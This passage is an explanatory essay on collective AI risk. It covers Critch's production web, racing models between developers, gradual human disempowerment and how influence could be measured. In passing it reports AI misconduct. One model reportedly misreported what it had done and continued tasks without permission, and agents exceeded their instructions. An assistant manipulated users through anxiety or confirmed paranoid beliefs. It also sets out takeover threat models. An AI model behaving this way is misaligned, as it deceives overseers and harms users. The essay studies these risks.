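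The variants clarify Critch's claim, but their matching endings are not evidence that a real economy would behave this way, because he chose all the endings himself. Evidence would have to come from real industries. He and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate.

War can follow the same pattern. In Critch's "flash war", two countries monitor each other's weapons and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's system raises a false alarm and everyone dies. The outcome is the same whether a machine launches the missiles or human officers do so on standing orders. More reliable sensors or less reliance on threats would make this less likely.

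Critch considers it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction and to reduce the competitive pressure. He also thinks that some agent-agnostic processes are good for us, and endorses one proposed by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a market in which organisations compete to regulate AI well.

### Sorting disasters by who is accountable

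Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, place the production web in a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm a whole society. They borrowed the method from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and divide all its possible causes into cases. They arrive at six types by asking whether one group is accountable for the technology, whether that group expected a major impact, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it meant to do harm, and whether it was acting for a state.

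| Type | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Diffusion of responsibility** | The production web | Regulation of algorithms like that of food and drugs, oversight of their combined effects, and a technical field that studies how algorithms and people interact |
| **2. Bigger than expected** | A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks | AI systems that predict and limit their own impact |
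| **3. Worse than expected** | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious | Better ways to learn what benefits people, including several people at once |
| **4. Wilful indifference** | A company profits from software that makes its users cause problems for each other, and ignores staff who complain | AI systems that outside auditors can understand, and industry standards |
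| **5. Criminal weaponisation** | Criminals turn delivery drones into bombers | Cryptography that stops people removing a program's safety checks |
| **6. State weaponisation** | Drone warfare escalates into mass killing | AI mediators, and ways for rivals to share control of powerful systems |

The first type needs no advanced technology. In one story, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to watch, so they focus on the unemployed, and the arrests make its predictions look right. The employers and the police each use a prediction that seems accurate, and no one is in charge of the loop as a whole.

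For the second type, Critch and Russell want AI systems to take account of how many copies of them are running. A chatbot can suggest lunch in Central Park to one person without causing a problem, but if a million copies each send someone there, the park will be too crowded for anyone to enjoy. To avoid this, each copy would need at least a rough estimate of how many others there are.

Better AI would not remove one problem with mediation between states. If two countries disagree about the future, a mediator can often get both to sign something like a bet, because each expects to win. Only one of them can be right, so a deal that looks good to both may treat one of them badly. Critch and Russell propose narrowing the disagreement before the two sides make a deal.

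The six types are defined so that they cover every case, but which type a disaster belongs to depends on what counts as one group. If ten AI companies cause a disaster that none of them is responsible for, it belongs to the first type. If the companies had set up a joint body beforehand, and that body had foreseen the danger and done nothing, the disaster would belong to the fourth. This suggests that one way to deal with diffuse responsibility is to create an organisation that people can hold to account.

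### A model of developers racing

Critch gives racing between AI companies as an example of an agent-agnostic process, because any company that keeps its safety standards falls behind. It is also the example with the clearest mathematics. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

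A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team finds losing the race as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

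*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each of them is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose from taking an extra risk.

When every team knows the others' capabilities and the strongest team leads the runner-up by *Δ*, the runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by at least *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

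With *μ* set to 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model. Adding teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own capability. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

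The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to compete. The result about information therefore may not count against Critch's hope that rivals will cooperate better if they can see into each other's systems. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy may hinder trust, and that teams that coordinate could leave the equilibrium altogether.

The model also gives some support to alignment research. If researchers found a way to halve the speed that a team gives up by being careful, teams would still race but would gain less from recklessness. The effect would be the same as doubling *μ*, which would cut the risk from 60 to 20 per cent for five teams with full enmity and no information.

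These percentages are not forecasts, because the teams, their capabilities and their enmity are all invented. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested adding a government regulator. The commenter also thought developers might need some kinds of safety to make their systems work in the real world, in which case caution would not always slow them down.

### Competitive pressure in 2025 and 2026

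In February 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a situation close to the version of the model with known capabilities. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports his view that if the United States and China were level in AI, nothing would stop both from pushing ahead. He wanted to use export controls to keep a two-year American lead, and to use part of that time to work on safety. In the model, a longer lead makes the leader safer, but enmity makes it less safe, and export controls may well increase both.

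A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment dated from the original 2023 version, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

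Anthropic (2026) gave a longer list of reasons: it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, so rivals can copy caution as well as recklessness. Companies have an interest in blaming competitors for unpopular decisions, so we can't tell from these statements how much competition contributed to the change.

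In April 2026, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding. Anthropic's restraint therefore did not keep the capability off the market. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version before the launch.

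Evidence on the other side came in September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training of its most advanced systems after some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as routine, on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users. His reasoning fits the LessWrong commenter's point that some kinds of safety are part of a working product.

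Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, should hold back its larger models until the end of the year unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. This kind of conditional restraint can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He also welcomed a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejected a full stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Investors evidently don't punish every delay, though one day's trading proves little.

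These decisions don't fit a race in which every company must keep cutting precautions or lose. But they followed months of public incidents and pressure, and they were small, voluntary and easy to reverse. Amodei proposed that governments block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, a rule that would also bind his competitors.

### Detecting a dangerous process and halting it

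A production web would look like prosperity while it was forming, so profits and customer satisfaction would not reveal it. Critch and Russell want institutions to monitor computing and communications worldwide and to assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy. They suggest mapping that part of the economy with diagrams like those engineers draw of software systems. On such a map, a group of industries that supplied one another and needed nothing from people would appear as a closed loop. It is an open question who should see the map, and they mention the general public, government agencies, an international organisation and a professional body as candidates.

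Using more AI systems as monitors may not help. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many agents share the same weakness, one unusual input can lead all of them to the same confident mistake. To a human supervisor, this looks the same as several checkers agreeing on the right answer. *System level safety evaluations* sets out a plan to test institutions instead, by having groups of AI agents attack them and checking whether a society under coordinated pressure still ends up with accurate beliefs.

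Responsibility is difficult to assign because the word has several meanings. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, one can ask who caused a harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who must pay for it and who deserves blame. Every company in the production web helped cause the disaster, but if each obeyed the law, perhaps none has to pay. Giving somebody the job of prevention in advance would solve part of this problem. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assigned the main responsibility for AI risks to developers and governing bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Those most responsible therefore have less incentive to act, although this is less true for extinction, which would kill developers too.

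Halting a process gets harder as people come to depend on it. The flash crash of 2010 did more than a trillion dollars of damage within minutes, but people could still step in and reverse it. In the production web scenario, a shutdown would have caused little disruption when only a few managers had lost their jobs. Researchers would therefore need measures of dependence that give a warning long before any harm appears.

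Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, proposed to the US Senate in 2023 that companies report large AI projects, such as those using more than 1,000 AI chips. Thresholds like this can miss dangers that arise when many smaller companies interact, which is why Critch and Russell say that auditing companies one at a time is not enough. Critch also asks how much competitive pressure an industry can tolerate, and what the people in it would need to see before accepting a new arrangement as more cooperative.

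He was troubled that hardly anyone doing technical work on extinction risk also did technical work on group behaviour. He suggested that AI researchers start with fast-moving stories, because machines make most of the decisions in them and a researcher can specify exactly how the machines make them. Researchers could later slow the stories down by giving some of the decisions back to people.

### Whether the production web is an alignment failure after all

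Kosoy objected in a comment on the post that the management software in the story was misaligned with the companies that owned it. Christiano agreed, and asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. He added that the machines in the story still obtain electricity and build factories, and that if they were aligned with their owners, they would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen.

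Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the automated executive at first checks in with its board regularly. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop checking in, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may even forbid. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owner satisfied for now while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

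One commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned and the main problem is the board's haste. If correcting it takes much of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

The two also disagreed about how strongly competition punishes people who care about anything besides growth. Christiano imagined an economy that saves 99 per cent of its income while he saves only 95 per cent. He estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, his share is multiplied by

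10,000^(0.95/0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69,

so he would lose less than a third, which makes his point stronger. This is related to the strategy-stealing argument, which holds that people with aligned AI can keep their influence by copying whatever works for their rivals. Critch agreed that keeping humans alive costs little in the long run. He feared that companies which ignored human values would pull ahead early on, and that others would copy them to keep up.

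Carl Shulman, who helped develop the racing model, argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the United States and China that they and everyone else were about to die. He said that a handful of governments hold enough of the world's wealth and force to impose a slowdown, and that they have regulated companies and invaded countries for far weaker reasons. He thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI system and its user would remove well over half of the risk. Critch put the chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out at 10 per cent or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at most about 3 per cent.

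The objection succeeds against the story as Critch wrote it. He describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training, which means the systems are misaligned. For the story to work with aligned systems, every owner would have to hear the warning and carry on anyway. The heads of leading AI companies have done something similar, speaking publicly about the danger while saying that none of them could slow down alone. But after the incidents of 2026, two of those companies slowed down a little without waiting for a law. Companies can change course in response to a warning, but somebody still has to turn the warning into an agreement that the others will keep.

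Critch wanted newcomers to work on bargaining and cooperation, but he didn't ask Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. He said he would send newcomers to alignment instead if technology companies ever stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted.

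## Research on the gradual loss of human influence

The companies in Critch's production web had opaque objectives that nobody had chosen, so the story was partly about misalignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and others, tries to reach a similar outcome without such objectives. It assumes that AI systems do roughly what their developers want and settle conflicting instructions tolerably well. People could still slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work they do there. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and each step may look like an improvement to whoever takes it.

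### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though often unjustly. People keep them that way partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly through implicit controls, which exist because institutions cannot run without people. A government needs a workforce healthy and educated enough to earn taxable income. A general needs obedient soldiers to stage a coup. A sect that told its members to stop eating would not survive.

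AI that can do people's work first weakens the implicit controls. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks democracy spread because countries with free and educated citizens had stronger economies and armies than their rivals. That advantage disappears once machines do the work and fight the wars. Millions of unemployed people would also have time to protest, so a government that restricted their freedom might outcompete one that didn't.

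The explicit controls weaken next. Consumers without wages have little to spend. Citizens can still vote, but a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to their views, a problem already seen in countries that depend on oil revenue. Politicians who rely on AI to draft and explain laws may approve texts they could not have written or criticised.

Culture depends on people's attention and on their survival. Tom Davidson, who disputes much of the argument, accepts this part in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Until now, groups whose beliefs made them unproductive tended to lose out to other groups. If machines do the productive work, a society can adopt beliefs that are very bad for its human members and stay rich.

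Losses of human influence in one system then spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on persuading the public that replacement is good, which brings them more profit. People usually use one system to repair another, for example by voting for labour laws when employers become too powerful. That remedy fails if the employers also have more influence over the vote.

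### What would make the loss permanent

The argument combines several claims, and they do different work.

| Claim | What it adds to the argument |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | People have leverage that they could lose |
| AI will do nearly all human work more cheaply | Institutions could manage without people |
| Competition rewards organisations that replace people | Institutions will replace people unless somebody intervenes |
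| Votes and property rights do not last without leverage | People lose their formal powers too |
| Losses in one system cause losses in the others | People cannot use one system to repair another |
| People cannot restore their influence later | The loss is permanent |

The top three claims could all be true while people lived comfortably on dividends and voted out any government they disliked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. A case for permanent disempowerment must therefore show both that people would lose influence and that they could never realistically regain it. The second part depends on the claims about votes and property, spreading losses, and restoration.

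Losses that spread can add up to a partial or total loss of influence, depending on how large each further loss is relative to the one before it. Suppose people lose 10 of their 100 points of influence to automation. If each loss causes another half its size elsewhere, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 points. If each causes another nine tenths its size, the total is 10 / (1 − 0.9), or all 100 points. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate this fraction. Davidson also asked why three systems that start out in good condition would not keep one another that way, since feedback can work in either direction.

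In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover their influence. AI systems in charge might not give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from thousands of decision processes would be expensive and complicated. The first reason mostly concerns misalignment, since an aligned AI would hand power back when told to, but the other two would apply even if every system were obedient.

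A formal model gives some support to the worry about skills. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who make decisions by combining their community's general knowledge with knowledge of their own circumstances. When someone works something out for herself, she also adds a little to the general knowledge. If AI gives her a good personal answer, she no longer has a reason to make the effort, and general knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the model, while very accurate AI does more harm than good and can push general knowledge past a tipping point. Better alignment would not remove this harm, because it comes from the quality of the advice. The result depends on the assumption that maintaining general knowledge takes constant human effort, so AI that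 also added to that knowledge could change the outcome.

### Projects for researchers

According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the paper's research priorities are to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement, find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and measure how well countermeasures work. The summary adds that the field still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the armed forces.

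In May 2025, Douglas published a longer list of concrete projects. He thought a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received.

Several of the projects test weak points in the argument. Economic models usually assume that property rights will hold, so Douglas wanted research on what maintains them and what might end them. He also wanted histories of earlier shifts in power that explained how influence moved between institutions, and research on how gradual disempowerment interacts with other dangers, because a remedy for one may worsen another. He guessed, for example, that putting all advanced AI development in a single national laboratory would reduce racing but might make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power against the state.

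Douglas worried that readers had reduced the argument to competition. Drugs, for example, can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, and a single world government would still have factions, flatterers and vote-buying. He suggested asking which parts of the problem would remain if AI delegates could bargain on everyone's behalf at no cost, or if one government could regulate all competition.

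The hardest item on Douglas's list is a theory of agents made up of other agents. A state shapes what its citizens want, and the citizens shape the state, so it isn't enough to say that one should obey the other. Douglas wants a formal account of why, for example, the American constitution has not led to all power ending up in one place. He suspected that this work might have to wait for aligned AI to help with it.

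Duvenaud described two further projects. One is a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much influence people are losing. The other is to train language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well they forecast later events. If the method worked, a model trained on text up to the present could forecast the effects of different policies. However, researchers can check such forecasts against history only for policies that were adopted. Economies have also always needed human labour, so accurate forecasts about the twentieth century may be weak evidence that the method can predict what happens if they stop needing it.

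Ideas for new institutions are less developed. Duvenaud proposes treating the written principles that developers give their AI systems as seriously as countries treat their constitutions. He doubts that giving every citizen a personal AI would be enough, because governments would be unlikely to let the public have systems capable of organising a coup or an effective protest.

### Counting who can decide

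In April 2026, RAND published *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, in which Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track how much say people keep as AI takes on more decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if the group adopts whatever all the coalition's members agree on. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

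In a made-up example, a town committee has five members and decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions. The town then replaces the committee members with AI systems, one at a time.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | With only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 people** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **4 people, 1 AI** | 4 | 6 | 0 |
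| **3 people, 2 AIs** | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| **2 people, 3 AIs** | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each replacement changes one seat. The first removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, but people can still easily outvote the AI. The third removes only one, but it lets the AI systems decide without any human support. If the three systems are copies that always vote the same way, they win every vote and act as a single member with three votes, which is the only minimal decisive coalition left. This matches the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

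They call this route AI enfranchisement, meaning that AI systems gain decision-making power. A second route is human disenfranchisement. If the town simply abolished two seats, every remaining coalition would be human, but three people would hold the power that five had held. The third is agenda control. If five people were choosing the site of a new school, an AI system might narrow ten possible sites down to two before the meeting. A count based only on the ballot would show no change, because any three members could still choose between those two sites, but no coalition could choose one of the other eight.

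The end state, a single minimal decisive coalition, is not by itself a reliable sign that humans have lost influence to AI. A five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one such coalition, consisting of all five members, and so does a country with a human dictator. Anyone using the measure would have to look at who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are. The mathematics also doesn't show that the end state is irreversible, because a dictator can resign. Boudreaux's case for irreversibility depends on separate reasons about skills, costs and the willingness to give power back.

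Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as warfare and critical infrastructure, and regular checks on whether organisations could return decisions to people. RAND is also developing "agency audits" for new AI models. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

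Override rates are hard to interpret, because people should override a system less often as it improves. Auditors could plant errors and count how many the human reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

A human member of a committee also has little influence if they always follow an AI's advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a user at first checks half of an assistant's answers and catches every bad answer she checks, so half of the bad ones get through. If a year of good answers leads her to check only one in twenty, 95 per cent of the bad ones get through, even though the assistant is no worse. A safety test at launch would miss this because it measures the harm that single answers can do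 before the user's habits have changed.

### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) had already provided evidence about real users in January 2026. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud were their co-authors.

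Some researchers study what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

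Transcripts rarely show what somebody truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for such harm. One AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The most common severe rating was for potential to distort someone's beliefs, which applied to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In one typical pattern, a user suspected that relatives or the government were spying on him, and the assistant agreed, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

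Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. About one in 2,100 showed a user acting on a distorted belief, for instance by ending a relationship, and most of these users kept believing it. In about one in 5,600, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant.

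The percentages make the ratings look more precise than they are. The model's rating fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but a model that called everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study also found that, between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common in conversations on which users had sent feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in which users sent feedback could explain the increase.

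We can learn little from this about the influence of people as a whole. Someone can have accurate beliefs and authentic values and still lose her job and her say in politics, and a country whose citizens let an assistant write their love letters may still have firm control of its army and budget. Moderate or severe potential for harm was also rarer in conversations on software, where AI was already doing a great deal of paid work (less than 1 per cent), than in those on relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent). The definition also leaves out any lost skill that does not distort a person's own beliefs, values or actions, such as navigating by the stars after GPS arrived. Yet a society that had forgotten how to run its power grid would have lost much of its ability to take back control.

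Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two levels. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams are more productive but their output reflects the human members' values less faithfully, important work will drift away from human values without anyone choosing this. The study did not test whether this is happening.

Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This bears more directly on the social argument, because developers have long used such approval to train assistants. A company that tries to please its customers may therefore make the problem worse. Even an Anthropic scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

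### Whether people could copy their competitors

An important objection is that people with aligned AI would not lose influence. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls the remaining 1 per cent. If the human share is divided into 99 equal parts, each with an aligned AI as capable as the misaligned one, then each aligned AI can copy whatever the misaligned AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, all 100 should do equally well on average, so people should keep 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano treats this as an assumption and examines ways it could fail. For example, people may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

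The symmetry also depends on everybody competing for a fixed prize, and it can break down when a conflict might destroy the prize. Suppose factions A and B each want to control the future. A values winning at 3, a victory for B at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or attack. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise destroys both sides. If A waits, B gets the same options, and if B waits too, each side has an even chance of winning.

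If A waits, B will attack, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and waiting is worth only 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while attacking is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. The two sides have the same weapons and skill, but A loses because it cares whether anybody survives. Copying B's strategy would leave A worse off. People who face a reckless rival, human or machine, could be in the same position unless the two sides can make an agreement.

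Strategy-stealing also preserves only people's shares of resources they can invest. Suppose a worker earns 50,000 a year from her job and 2,000 from her savings. If AI makes her labour worthless, she loses 96 per cent of her income. Her aligned AI can help the remaining 2,000 grow as fast as anyone else's money, but influence will now be divided as wealth is today.

Davidson accepts this and concludes that power would become concentrated among people, while AI systems would still own little or nothing. He sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital, because a human owner can let her AI make as much money as possible without ever checking in. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give people the proceeds.

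Kulveit replied that the arrangement would depend more heavily on the state, which enforces both property and taxes. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state completely. Another commenter said the difference is that losing property would do more harm, since a worker whose savings are stolen can live on her wages, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The same commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI start-ups in 2025. Anthropic's shares have since gone on public sale, but their buyers missed the company's earlier growth. Such barriers help explain how some people could fall behind others, but not so much how people could fall behind machines, which generally face the same barriers.

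### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

The other main objection is that people would see the danger coming. Carl Shulman had raised it about the production web, and Davidson raises it in response to Kulveit and colleagues. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them can have a truthful adviser more intelligent than any human. Davidson cannot see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, when they could ask their advisers how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Duvenaud is far more pessimistic, and estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

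Kulveit thinks Davidson overestimates how much power the people at the top have. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent, whereas medieval kings had a large say in both. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to be aligned with the institution rather than its formal leader. If they served the American state as a whole, people might end up approving decisions that the state's institutions had already made. If they served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and both its citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

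Davidson asked why the leaders would not notice this and change the systems' goals. Another critic disputed the history, arguing that kings did not lose their power smoothly or without noticing. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered those executions. On that view, the decline of monarchy is a better parallel for a violent AI takeover than for a gradual one.

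The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but that power passed to other people, who had money, soldiers and aims of their own. Aligned AI systems would have no aims that competed with their principals'. The case that most people could lose their influence is therefore much stronger than the case that everybody could. Most people losing their influence could still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. But it changes what researchers should look for, because some people would gain from the process and have a reason to defend it.

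One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a reason why even the winners might give up control. A leader might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI is free to act without constraint. If enough leaders accepted, the others would feel pressure to do the same to keep up. Leaders who preferred to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

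Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the argument relies on most users preferring AI systems that tell them what they want to hear. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of others adapt their systems for customers. The systems do not seek power, but they flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Truthful systems are still available, but when their users warn everyone else, the warnings are taken as an insult. The scenario is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' study, in which users approved of conversations that could mislead them. It also no longer assumes full alignment, because these systems don't serve their users' real interests.

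Davidson also questions whether it is bad to hand decisions to AI, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and a well-aligned system might govern far better, much as an adult makes better decisions than a ten-year-old. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people should decide this themselves. He would not object if they chose to give up control after careful thought, but he doesn't want competition to decide for them.

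Finally, Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and they will have better AI to help. This is a reasonable argument for delaying work on remedies that depend on knowing what future institutions look like, but a poor one for delaying measurement, because nobody in 2036 will be able to test how many planted errors officials would have caught in 2026.

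### Keeping people useful

Much of the practical work aims to prolong the period in which people and AI achieve more together than AI does alone. Douglas wanted developers to build more systems that complement people. He thought many companies were aiming for fully general agents because these were easy to imagine, and that better examples of complementary systems might attract some of the investment. Workshop Labs, a start-up Duvenaud mentioned, was trying to let people create and own digital copies of their expertise.

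Critics commenting on Douglas's list said that full automation would arrive soon anyway, and that such work would at best delay it slightly or make people somewhat more productive beforehand. They thought it might not even do that, because the surest way to make AI more helpful to people is to make it more capable in general, and a more useful product attracts more investment. One commenter added that automating 90 per cent of a job can be worth almost nothing if a person still has to be present for the rest, so a company gains most of the value only when it removes the person altogether.

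Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come eventually, but he valued the extra time because people could use it, with AI's help, to prepare for what follows. He considered the work neglected, though he did not call it the most important. The value of the delay depends on its length and on what people do with it. Six more months would help little if governments spent them waiting, but could matter a great deal if governments had already drafted rules on human participation and only needed time to pass them.

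*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Wars, shortages or public resistance could interrupt that progress, and people who had kept their skills would then be better able to take back decisions. An interruption would help less if people already depended on AI for their basic needs, as they do in the production web scenario.

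## Research on collective decisions and accountability

If people are to keep a say over AI, large groups that disagree need ways to decide what AI systems should do, and outsiders need ways to hold accountable the companies that build them. Critch's 2020 ranking put research on both problems near the top, although most of the work so far has been about fairness.

### Adding up preferences

Social choice theory begins with a problem that can arise among just three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a household robot and must agree on what it does first.

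| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Cook | Clean | Garden |
| **Ben** | Clean | Garden | Cook |
| **Cleo** | Garden | Cook | Clean |

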